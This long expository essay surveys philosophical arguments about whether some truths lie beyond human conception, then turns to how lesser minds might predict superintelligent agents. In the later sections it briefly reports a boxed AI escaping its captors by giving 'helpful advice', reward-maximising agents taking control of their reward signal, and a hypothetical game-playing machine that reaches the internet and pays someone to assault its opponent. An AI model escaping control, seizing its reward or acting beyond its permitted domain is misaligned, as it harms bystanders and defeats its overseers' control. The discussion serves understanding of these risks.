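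He then raises an objection to his own argument. We know Maxwell's equations, so we can say what the nine-year-olds are missing, but nobody can say what we might be missing. The story about the nine-year-olds uses only concepts that we have, so it may not give any meaning to the idea of something beyond our concepts.

Nagel answers by imagining that one of the nine-year-olds, whom he calls Realist junior, takes up philosophy. Nobody in his world has a greater mind. He wonders whether there are things that he and everyone like him could never understand, and in fact there are. A companion would be wrong to tell him that his question is meaningless just because nobody can say what these things would be. If his question makes sense, it is hard to see why it would be nonsense when we ask it.

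This is a good answer to Davidson too. Nobody among the nine-year-olds can write the right-hand side of Tarski's line for a sentence that their language cannot translate. But a philosopher among them who concluded from this that there are no truths beyond their language would be wrong, since Maxwell's equations are true. Davidson also says, in a parenthesis, that he will neglect "possible asymmetries", meaning cases in which one language translates into another but not the reverse. The nine-year-olds' language is related to ours in this way, and ours to that of the superior beings.

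Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel never says why anyone would believe that general ideas reach no further than specific ones. Nagel quotes Davidson's conclusion about truth and translation but does not discuss the appeal to Tarski that supports it. Edward thinks Nagel has only explained why it is natural to think that some things are beyond us, which Nagel's opponents already know. This is like trying to refute determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

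Edward is right that Nagel leaves out Davidson's reasons. But Edward sets aside an objection that Nagel raises against his own view, along with Nagel's reply. That reply doesn't only appeal to what seems natural. If an argument leads the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, something is wrong with it, even if nobody has yet found the faulty step.

Nagel also calls his opponents' view a form of idealism, which Edward understands as the doctrine that nothing exists independently of minds. In a second paper, *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward argues that the label is wrong. Someone can hold that everything is the sort of thing humans could conceive of and still believe that there were mountains before there were humans.

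### The child who cannot follow a mate in four

Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds might speak a language as rich as ours, such as English. Their language could then express Maxwell's equations, although none of them would understand the sentences. Edward defends Davidson in this way, using an example from chess.

A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. They go through it in words and then on the board, but the child cannot follow. After some tests, the players find that the child can understand simple forced mates but will never understand one this complicated. Yet the explanation uses only the kinds of concepts the child already has, such as king, move and checkmate.

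The explanation is difficult because of how it combines these concepts. The child has to see that there is a first move after which, whatever the opponent replies, there is a second move after which, whatever the opponent replies, there is a third, and so on up to the mate. If the opponent has three possible replies at each of their three turns, the child has to keep track of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines of play, and if there are ten, 1,000. Someone who has a concept can use it in some thoughts, but not necessarily in every thought that could be built from it. The rules of a language, however, allow sentences of any length and complexity. So even if every truth can be put into English, there may be some that no human could understand.

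Edward concludes that Davidson can consistently hold that every truth is expressible in our language and that some things are beyond our conception. The two claims are consistent only if "beyond our conception" includes whatever we cannot understand. The mate in four is not strictly inconceivable to the child, who has all the concepts. It may not be ineffable in Hofweber's sense either, since he does not count limits of time and memory, and with enough paper and patience the child could perhaps check the 27 lines one at a time. But the child might check every line and still not see why the attack works, just as a reader could check every line of the Riemann proof without seeing why the hypothesis is true.

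The example also shows that Davidson's conclusion offers little reassurance. Even if a superior being told us everything it knew in correct English, we might be no better off than the child at the chessboard.

### Hofweber's case that no fact is ineffable

Hofweber thinks that most philosophers, given their other views, ought to believe in ineffable facts. One of his reasons is that there could be aliens whose minds exceed ours as ours exceed those of honeybees. He also explains why we would never run into such facts. He imagines that the whole numbers, positive and negative, can think but can only add, subtract and multiply. Every calculation they could do would give a whole number, so they would conclude that there were no other numbers, although infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1. If they could also divide, they would discover their mistake as soon as they tried 1 ÷ 2. Human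 concepts may be closed in the same way, so that whenever we can describe an event we can also describe its cause, and nothing we investigate leads us to a fact we cannot conceive.

But Hofweber believes that all of this rests on a mistake about the word "fact". If his daughter wants a unicorn, then she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. "Something" here sums up the ways one could complete the sentence, such as "she wants a unicorn" or "she wants a pony", rather than picking out an object she wants. Hofweber thinks we talk about facts in the same way, a view he calls internalism. "Humans can represent every fact" then sums up an endless series of claims: humans can represent that grass is green, that snow is white, and so on through all the sentences of our language. Every claim in the series is true, because we represent what a sentence states by using it, so on this view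 no fact is ineffable.

Externalism, the rival view, holds that facts are things that exist whether or not anyone can describe them, and that phrases like "that grass is green" refer to them. Hofweber accepts that if externalism is right, we should expect some facts to be ineffable. He thinks the choice between the two views is largely an empirical question about how human language works, and he sides with internalism.

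This argument may look like the trick of a man who "proves" that he owns everything by using "everything" to mean only his own possessions. Hofweber replies that the man is leaving out things that exist, whereas for an internalist there are no further facts to leave out. On this view, the aliens might have far better spaceships than ours, but they could not represent more facts. If they had something like truth that we could not express, it would not be truth.

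Nagel's nine-year-olds are a difficulty for this argument too. Suppose their language lacks the means to state Maxwell's equations. Their philosophers could go through every sentence of that language, note that they could represent what each one meant, and conclude that no fact was beyond them. They could reach this conclusion whether or not the world contained things that only a greater mind could represent, so our being able to reason in the same way is no evidence that we are in a better position. Hofweber could reply that the nine-year-olds' word "fact" does not mean what ours does. But then our word may differ from the aliens' word in the same way. Even if he is right about the meaning of "fact", we would still be unable to represent whatever the aliens' word covers and ours does not.

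Hofweber has since developed the view at length in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (Hofweber, 2023). He argues that human minds constrain the totality of facts without constructing it, while the totality of things is completely independent of us. One worry is that a conclusion drawn from our concepts may be wrong if the concepts are flawed. His solution, which he also sets out in *Inescapable concepts* (Hofweber, 2022), is to rely on a few concepts that people cannot rationally give up if they want to inquire into anything at all. He takes these to include truth and fact.

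Richardson (2025), in *Neo-Hegelian Idealism*, objects that such concepts are more plausibly products of history. He suggests that inquiry needs something that performs a certain function, and that different concepts have performed it at different times. If so, Hofweber's argument may apply only to the concept of a fact that people happen to have now. A later or greater mind might use something else instead. Wolpert had this kind of possibility in mind when he compared humans to a paramecium that lacks the idea of a question.

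### Borrowing a word from a greater mind

The philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether a language could differ from ours in the basic kinds of meaning its expressions have, and not only in vocabulary and grammar. According to Mahant's (2025) review of his book *Alien Structure*, Eklund's main reason for saying yes is that it would be a miracle if familiar languages included every possible kind.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that we could borrow whatever words we lacked. If an angel used the word "flurg", we could introduce a word of our own and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. People often do something like this. For example, a person blind from birth can use "scarlet" to talk about scarlet because other people can see it. Richardson argues that we could even stipulate that our word has the same logical form as the angel's,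 though he allows that this may be impossible in practice.

But borrowing names can make it too easy to express a truth. Suppose that an alien knows a truth that it cannot explain to us, and calls it "Bill". We could then say "Bill is true" and be right, but we would have learned only that the alien knows something, not what it knows. Hofweber finds this too shallow a success, and for his own purposes he does not allow speakers to borrow names for whole facts.

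Richardson's own account of what we would be missing is more helpful. He distinguishes two ways of understanding an utterance. A hearer understands it *indirectly* if they know that it has a certain meaning, and *directly* if they think the thought it expresses. People could understand an alien language indirectly by borrowing its words. Direct understanding might take mental abilities that humans lack, and in Richardson's view this is what would make the language alien. The blind villagers could borrow "scarlet" from the traveller, and even teach it to their children, without ever thinking what the traveller thinks.

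## Whether language, mathematics and computers remove the limit

Even if it makes sense to speak of things no human could conceive, humans may have escaped the limits on what worms and monkeys can think about. Language, mathematics and computers have let people think about electrons and curved space, which no unaided brain could have done. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether there is anything humans still cannot conceive with such tools.

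### The case for a fixed limit

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, compares humans with rats in a maze. Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but not a prime-number maze. As *Cognitive Capacity* explains, a rat in such a maze must turn right at every branch whose number is prime (divisible only by itself and 1), such as the second, third, fifth and seventh. Chomsky says that no amount of training helps, because rats lack the concept. He cites no experiment, and a rat with a good memory might learn the 25 right turns up to the 97th branch by rote, but it would not know what to do at the 101st.

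Chomsky calls an open question a *problem* if humans could in principle solve it, and a *mystery* if the structure of their minds prevents them from solving it. A mystery for one species may be easy for another. He considers it a truism that some questions are mysteries for humans. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives minds their abilities limits them in the same way.

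In *Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) used "epistemic boundedness" to mean that the mind's structure limits the problems humans can solve. He argued that anything able to learn, unlike a brick, must have some built-in structure, and that any such structure will restrict what the mind can believe. Fodor also held that all basic concepts are innate and that people can only combine them. If so, people could never grasp a truth that required a basic concept they weren't born with.

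Chomsky and Fodor do not say which truths these are, but the philosopher Colin McGinn does. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and that humans are cognitively closed to this property. When people look inward, they find conscious states but not how these depend on the brain. He argues that studying the brain from outside will not reveal the connection either.

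McGinn later conjectured that humans understand a subject only by finding its basic parts and the laws by which they combine, a method he called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". Physics explains objects as combinations of particles, and linguistics explains sentences as combinations of words. Conscious states do not seem to be combinations of brain parts in this sense, so McGinn concludes that humans cannot explain them.

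The conjecture is doubtful. The philosopher Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, points out that statistical sciences such as economics and epidemiology do not appear to work this way. Even if all human science did, consciousness might still be a combination of parts, though nobody can now see how.

### Finding a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two things people mean by "understanding". *Representational access* to something is the ability to state a true theory of it, whether or not the theory makes intuitive sense. *Psychological grasp* is the sense of understanding a theory, whether or not the theory is true. Someone can have either without the other, which gives four combinations:

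| | With psychological grasp | Without psychological grasp |
|---|---|---|
| With representational access | People can find the true theory, and it makes sense to them | People can find the true theory, but it never makes sense to them |
| Without representational access | The true theory is out of reach, but a false one makes sense to people | The true theory is out of reach, and would make no sense if someone revealed it |

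According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn concludes that people can never find the true theory of consciousness because they cannot make sense of it. He describes the link between brain and mind as "eerie" and says that the head spins. These reactions are evidence of how the problem feels, but scientists might still find the right theory and be unable to make sense of it.

Quantum mechanics may already be a theory of this kind. It allows a particle to be in a superposition, which Vlerick and Boudry describe as being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever intuitively grasp what that is like. But physicists can use the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes over time, to predict what their instruments will show. If the theory is correct at least in outline, humans have access to this part of reality without grasping it. Haldane's barnacles, who could calculate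 depth but not imagine it, were in the same position.

Chomsky takes a gloomier view of a similar case. Galileo thought a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that did what it described. Isaac Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, and Newton himself called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. In Chomsky's view, physicists never overcame the difficulty, but gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

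Chomsky may be right about the history, but Newton had the concept of gravity and could calculate orbits with it. He lacked a psychological grasp of how gravity could work, and such a failure may not be permanent. Vlerick and Boudry quote the observation that the ideas that the Earth moves and that microbes can kill were once as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics is now.

McGinn has an argument that does not depend on our being baffled. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would have to mention that experience. He asks how anyone could understand the theory without knowing what the experience is like, which humans cannot know. But scientists could perhaps use a borrowed word for the experience, as the blind villagers might use "scarlet", and still correctly identify the brain states that produce it. McGinn would presumably answer that such a theory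 leaves the mystery unsolved, in which case he is asking for more than a true theory.

Vlerick and Boudry's reply therefore shows that being baffled by something does not mean the human mind is closed to it, but they acknowledge that this does not show the mind to be open to everything. Quantum mechanics cannot show this either, because humans did find that theory, even if it strikes them as odd, whereas the rat in the maze has no theory of prime numbers at all.

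### Tools and questions

Vlerick accepts that the human brain has built-in limits but denies that anything in the world must therefore be beyond human understanding. One of his reasons is that different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. For example, one creature might locate a point by two coordinates, and another by dividing space into squares, then dividing the square that contains the point into smaller squares, and so on. Neither could use the other's method, but both could locate any point as precisely as they liked. So there may be theories that only aliens could think of, about things that humans understand perfectly well in their own way.

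His other reason is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge human abilities by the unaided brain. That is like estimating what a crane can lift from the strength of its operator. McGinn compares thinking with flying, which he says people should not even attempt, but people fly in aeroplanes every day. Vlerick argues that tools can even change the way people think. Kant held that the human mind had to conceive of space and time as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein conceived of them differently with the help of mathematics and other people's measurements. To establish closure, someone would have to show that no possible tool could help, and nobody can list the tools of the future.

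This is a strong objection to the claim that limits on the brain *must* put something out of reach, but a weaker reason to think that nothing is out of reach, because tools can provide an ability without the concept behind it. If an experimenter fitted a prime-number maze with a lamp that lit up at every prime-numbered branch, a rat could learn to turn right whenever the lamp was on. It would run the maze perfectly without knowing anything about primes. The experimenter, however, had to know what a prime was in order to build the lamp. People would have to invent a tool for an inconceivable subject without such knowledge, unless they came upon the tool by accident or a greater mind gave it to them.

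The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, also stresses tools, and doubts that anyone could master long division without something to write on. His best-known objection is to McGinn's comparison of humans facing consciousness to monkeys, who cannot grasp what an electron is. Dennett replies that a monkey cannot understand the questions about electrons either, and "isn't baffled, not even a little bit", whereas people do understand the questions about consciousness. He challenges McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

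McGinn had already imagined a mind that could ask a question but not understand the answer. It forms ideas only by copying what it perceives, so it has no concept of an atom, yet it might well wonder why ice melts. Another candidate is a child who asks why a chess player resigned but will never be able to follow the mate in four. Both examples are invented, so Dennett can fairly say that they establish nothing about real minds. But they do show that his challenge can be met in principle, and that understanding a question doesn't guarantee understanding its answer.

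Dennett's argument also helps only with questions that people can already ask. Like the monkey, they would not be baffled by something truly inconceivable to them.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A review in *Physics Today* describes the book's theme as the unlimited problem-solving ability of reason. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

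Deutsch says this cannot be so. If human brains merely lack speed or memory, computers can compensate, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means a limitation that no such aid could overcome, Deutsch thinks he is really claiming that the world cannot be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that humans are *universal explainers*, beings that can understand anything that can be understood.

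Deutsch's argument about the supernatural fails. A chimpanzee that said quantum theory was beyond all chimpanzees would be right, and the world would be no less explicable for that. Fodor believes that human understanding has limits, but he shares some of Deutsch's unease. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, he asks how having an explanation that only God could understand differs from having none. One difference is that whoever has the explanation can use it, and others can observe the results without understanding it. For example, humans use quantum theory to build lasers, and chimpanzees can see the light they produce.

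Chomsky replies to Deutsch that a search can be infinite but still limited. English has infinitely many sentences, for example, but none of them is Greek. The same point counters Dennett's argument that people who can understand all the sentences of their language should be able to understand the ones that explain consciousness. The explanation might not be among those sentences, or it might be too complicated for anybody to follow.

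Deutsch's more interesting point is that brains and computers are already universal in what they can compute. The idea comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device with a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state, each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and what state to enter next. For example, two rules are enough to add 1 to a number written as a row of strokes. If the head reads a stroke, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops.

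Turing proved that a single machine can imitate all the others, provided that someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. Such a machine is *universal*. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every calculation that any step-by-step method can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, because following the rules takes no insight. This suggests the following argument:

1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
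2. A greater mind's thinking is a computation.
3. So a person could carry out every step of a greater mind's thinking.
4. So a person could understand whatever a greater mind understands.

Deutsch thinks there could be several levels of universality, and he only tentatively assumes that humans acquired all of them in one jump, so he does not simply equate computing with explaining. But without some connection between the two, the universality of computers would not be evidence about what humans can understand.

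One participant in the discussion objects that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no human has. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That reply is reasonable for any computation that fits in the materials people can get, but the argument has worse problems.

### The cost of following a faster mind

If a greater mind performed 10¹⁵ steps a second, a person working through them by hand at one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thinking. Eight billion people dividing the work equally could finish in about a day and a half, but only if no step depended on the result of another. Even then, each person would have followed only a tiny fraction of the steps.

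Deutsch would tell these people to use a computer. A fast enough computer would finish the steps in a second, but the people would have only its output, which they might understand no better than they understood the greater mind.

However, needing a huge number of steps does not by itself make a computation impossible to understand. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁵ one at a time also takes about 10¹⁵ steps, but anyone who knows that the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1) ÷ 2 can get the answer in three steps. So a person might understand an enormous computation if it had a shortcut and somebody could find it.

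Finding the process that explains a system's behaviour could be very hard. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes proofs by Rich and colleagues about a scientist who tries to infer this process from what the system does and some knowledge of its inner workings. If explanations can be of any length, no algorithm can solve this problem in general. If there is a maximum length, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that for all known methods, the time needed in the worst cases grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. For example, if the time doubled with every extra symbol, a search for an explanation 100 symbols long could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 million years at 10¹⁵ steps a second.

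These results hold even when the system runs efficiently, so a mind could think quickly and still be extremely hard to explain. But they concern the general problem, and scientists often make do with approximate explanations of particular cases. The results also apply to any greater mind that works by ordinary computation, so it would have the same trouble explaining an even greater mind.

A mind can have these limits without lacking any concept. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) makes a similar point about Fodor, who had discussed hypotheses that a mind cannot entertain because it lacks the concepts to express them. A mind can also be limited by its syntax, its ability to come up with explanations, or the way its thinking is physically implemented. Computers and collaboration can greatly extend limits of this kind, but they do not remove them.

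### Carrying out steps and understanding them

Even with unlimited time, a person might not be able to understand everything a greater mind understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book for replying to Chinese messages. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person in the room has no idea what they mean. Someone who spent 32 million years working through a greater mind's thinking could likewise have no idea what it was about.

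A participant in the discussion of Deutsch gives a more ordinary example. They say they could have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on which computers run. They could then have performed any operation in a later university course without knowing why. If they had forgotten a step, they could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing.

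In such cases the person and the paper may understand together, but Rees was asking what human brains can grasp. The same participant allows that if someone gradually improved their brain with new hardware, the person they became might eventually understand anything. That person would still be unable to explain it to the one who started the process, for whom it might be inconceivable in the strict sense.

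Universal hardware alone also doesn't show that a creature can understand everything. An ant's nervous system might be a universal computer too if it had enough memory, but nobody thinks ants can therefore understand calculus. Defenders of human universality have a good reply. Nobody can teach an ant to use its hardware that way, whereas people can learn how a universal machine works, and in fact invented it. In their view, humans are universal *learners*, and no higher kind of learner is possible.

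That answers the objection about the ant, but the argument no longer rests on Turing's proof that one machine can imitate all the others. It now rests on the claim that a creature able to learn about universal machines can learn everything else. Nobody has shown this, and it is an empirical claim about human beings, supported by the great variety of things they have learned so far.

The claim also needs a sharp threshold, and it is not obvious where that would be. Some adults never master decimals, however patient their teachers are. If being a universal learner is all or nothing, either the threshold falls between these adults and Einstein or all humans are on the same side of it. If it is a matter of degree, there may be degrees above the human one. Cantlon (2024) finds that humans outdo other primates across many domains, including basic memory for objects, and not through a single special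 ability. We would expect this if humans simply had more of a general capacity, though having more of a capacity can sometimes make a new kind of thought possible, as language may have done.

### Machines with oracles

Wolpert questions the assumption that a greater mind would be an ordinary computer. There are well-defined questions that no Turing machine can answer, the most famous being whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that a program H could always answer this correctly. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out what that program does when given its own text, and does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When given its own text, D stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

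An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any such question about ordinary programs in one step. A Turing machine with this oracle can do things that no ordinary one can do in any amount of time. But the same proof applies to programs that use the oracle, so deciding which of those programs stop takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Wolpert concludes that however people add to their minds, they will be weaker than minds higher up this hierarchy. He also describes another hierarchy, in which the stronger machines can easily solve problems that are extremely hard for the weaker ones.

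A "universal" machine can simulate any ordinary Turing machine, but not one with an oracle, a device that solves problems no ordinary Turing machine can. If a greater mind had an oracle, a person with a pencil could not carry out all of its thinking, even in principle. But nobody has built an oracle or found one in nature, so the hierarchy of oracle machines gives us little reason to expect such a mind.

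A mind with a halting oracle would also have an extra ability, but not necessarily an extra concept. People understand what such an oracle does. One could have settled the Riemann hypothesis in a single step, because mathematicians can write a program that stops if and only if the hypothesis is false. Now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis, we know that the oracle would have answered "runs for ever". But it would have given no reason, and its owner might have understood why the hypothesis is true no better than anyone else.

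### Bigger brains

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), thinks that universality is too common to set humans apart. He holds that systems of all kinds above a low threshold, including systems throughout nature, perform computations as sophisticated as any others. Brains do something more specialised, turning signals from a few million sensors into a single stream of decisions. An adult can keep only about five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason people cannot run programs in their heads.

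According to Wolfram, much of the world is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run through its steps one by one. But every such system also contains pockets of regularity that allow shortcuts, just as a formula can give a sum without adding every term. Brains survive by finding these pockets, and people turn them into concepts. A bigger brain could hold more of them. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can already form millions of internal groupings, most of which have no name in any language. He leaves open how many of these groupings would be useful as concepts.

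On this account, no brain of any size would overcome irreducibility, but a bigger one might follow more deeply nested sentences, build abstractions on top of other abstractions, notice connections between fields that no human has time to learn, and control more things at once. Wolfram says that people learned to fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers handled most of the flying. The controllers made these flights possible without enabling pilots to do the same work themselves.

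He is undecided about how alien the new abstractions would be. In his experience, most advanced ideas turn out to involve familiar patterns of thought. His own discovery that very simple rules can produce very complex behaviour was an exception, and led him to a different way of thinking. He compares a human listening to a bigger brain with a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects the bigger brain could give us a rough version of its ideas, like an explanation for a five-year-old. All of this is conjecture, based largely on how neural networks have improved with size and on his decades of designing a computer language.

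If he is right, humans could define many of a bigger brain's concepts but hardly use them. If one of its words took us ten pages to define, a patient person could learn the definition and check on paper whether the word applied to a given case. The concept would therefore be conceivable by the strict standard. But if the bigger brain routinely combined a hundred such words in a single thought, the person would have to keep a thousand pages in mind at once to follow it.

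## Predicting what a greater intelligence will achieve without knowing how

People might be able to predict what a greater mind would achieve even if they could never follow its thoughts. Vernor Vinge ran into an obstacle to this early in his writing career, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell wrote back, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who wants to show what such a character would do has to think of it first. Vinge recalled the letter in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and the passage opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI.

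In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge extended this difficulty from fiction to forecasting. Science-fiction writers had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to their own time. Vinge placed the wall at the arrival of greater-than-human minds, which he expected between 2005 and 2030, and thought that beyond it "our models must be discarded".

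Yet Vinge makes several predictions about strongly superhuman minds. He expects them to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expects the fast mind in his locked house to get out by giving its captors "helpful advice". He predicts the escape without knowing what the advice would be, and his argument doesn't depend on knowing it.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

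In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive at the airport. An astronomer usually predicts where a planet will be by calculating its path step by step, whereas the passenger can predict where the drive will end without knowing any of the steps, or even where in the city it began.

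In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So its programmers, who were far weaker players than Kasparov, could not have known its moves in advance. They did know that it would play to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of being less sure of a more capable agent's next action and more sure of the outcome.

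Chess ratings put numbers on the outcome. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, if one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A gap of 400 points gives 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Over several games the result becomes more certain still. If there are no draws, a player with a 400-point advantage will win at least six games out of ten about 999 times in 1,000.

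The formula uses only the gap in ratings, so an observer can apply it without knowing how to play chess. Predicting the moves is much harder. Even an observer who could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time would get all 40 right in a 40-move game only about once in a trillion games.

Deep Blue's moves are unpredictable to an observer, but they are not random. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. If the observer gives a strange-looking knight move a probability of 2%, RandomBlue will play it one time in fifty, however bad it is. Deep Blue will play it only if its search has rated it above every other move. The observer therefore has the same expectations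 about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to do far better in the game. An opponent who sees the knight move should be worried if Deep Blue played it, but glad if RandomBlue did.

This can happen only because the observer cannot work out where every line of play leads. An observer who could do so would already know whether the knight move was best and would not need the 2%.

### Goals, competence and rich domains

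To predict the outcome, an observer has to know what the agent is trying to do. The rules of chess define winning, but Kasparov might try to lose to a small child. A machine's goal is easy to mistake. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) reports that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed mathematically that several kinds of advanced agent built to maximise a reward signal would take direct control of the signal. Someone who expected such an agent to pursue the task behind the reward would predict the wrong result. An observer who does not know an agent's final goal may still predict some of the means it will use, such as gathering energy, but that requires a separate argument.

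The observer also needs evidence that the agent is competent. Elo ratings summarise the results of past games, so the formula cannot predict how well a mind that has never played will do. Competence also depends on the setting. Yudkowsky's friend has to know the city as well as how to drive, and Kasparov's chess rating is not evidence that he could find the airport.

Finally, the agent needs a *rich domain*, a field of action too large to search through, where agents keep finding better strategies. Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain, because there are at most 9 × 8 × ... × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and an ordinary adult can learn never to lose. Against that adult, even a far greater intelligence would have an expected score of 0.5, so predicting its victory would be wrong. The adult also knows the best replies and might predict many of its moves. Arbital's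 *Vinge's Principle* therefore restricts the claim that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one's exact moves to domains too complicated for perfect play.

Confining an agent to a simple domain is harder than it looks. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical machine that plays noughts and crosses but can also turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter. It gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The game is still simple, but the machine is no longer acting only within it.

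### The air-conditioner sketch

Deep Blue's opponents could at least list its options, because every move it might make was a legal chess move. Outside a game, there may be no such list. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century judging ways to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, even if they hadn't thought of it. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a working model, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything.

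In an air conditioner, a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates in a coil of pipe indoors, and a compressor then squeezes the vapour so that it releases the heat outside. Someone who did not know that evaporation and compression have these effects would see only a loop of pipe and a machine that gets hot. An agent has *strong cognitive uncontainability* for an observer if it can win by using options that the observer could not recognise as good even when shown them beforehand.

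A patient teacher could explain an air conditioner to an 11th-century reader, who already has the concepts of heat, liquid and pressure or could soon acquire them. The device is therefore far from inconceivable to that reader in the strict sense. Some of a superhuman agent's strategies may rely on concepts that are harder to teach, a possibility that researchers have explored in experiments with the chess program AlphaZero. But an observer can be unable to judge a plan even when the concepts behind it would be easy to teach.

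The reader could still predict the result. If a stranger had cooled every house in the village by methods nobody understood, and now promised to cool one more, it would be reasonable to expect a cool house. But the reader could not look over the stranger's plans and throw out the bad ones, and might well reject the air conditioner and keep the river water.

### What Yampolskiy's proof excludes

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument about Deep Blue into a general proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system that is smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. The proof proceeds by contradiction:

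1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from 2 to 3 works only if the person can predict *all* the decisions. Someone who predicts that a chess program will recapture its opponent's queen has matched the program on one move, which doesn't make them its equal. The proof rules out only a person who is right every time. Someone could still be right 999 times in 1,000, and each decision could still be one that somebody could have predicted.

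Even a person who predicted the superintelligence correctly every time might not be as smart as it is, depending on how they made the predictions. A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. In practice this is hopeless, as it would be for any other mind much faster than the person following it by hand. But a person might instead have a second copy of the machine, or might have read its plans. The proof therefore applies only to people who have to rely on their own thinking.

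Yampolskiy accepts that people can typically predict what an intelligent system will do overall without knowing the steps in between, just as they can predict many physical processes without following each atom. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that even some computationally irreducible systems become predictable when one ignores the fine detail.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable. This does not follow from the proof. A chess program that can output only legal moves will never make an illegal one, however surprising its play. His remark that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, most of them with harmful side effects, is a better reason for concern. An observer who knows only an agent's goal can predict only the part of the outcome that the goal covers. Yudkowsky can predict that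 his friend will get him to the airport, but he can't predict whether the car will hit a cyclist on the way unless he also knows that his friend cares about cyclists.

### Legg's theorems on prediction

A greater mind also has to make predictions, and there are mathematical limits on how well any mind can do this. The computer scientist Shane Legg proved several of them in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one, and it *learns to predict* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

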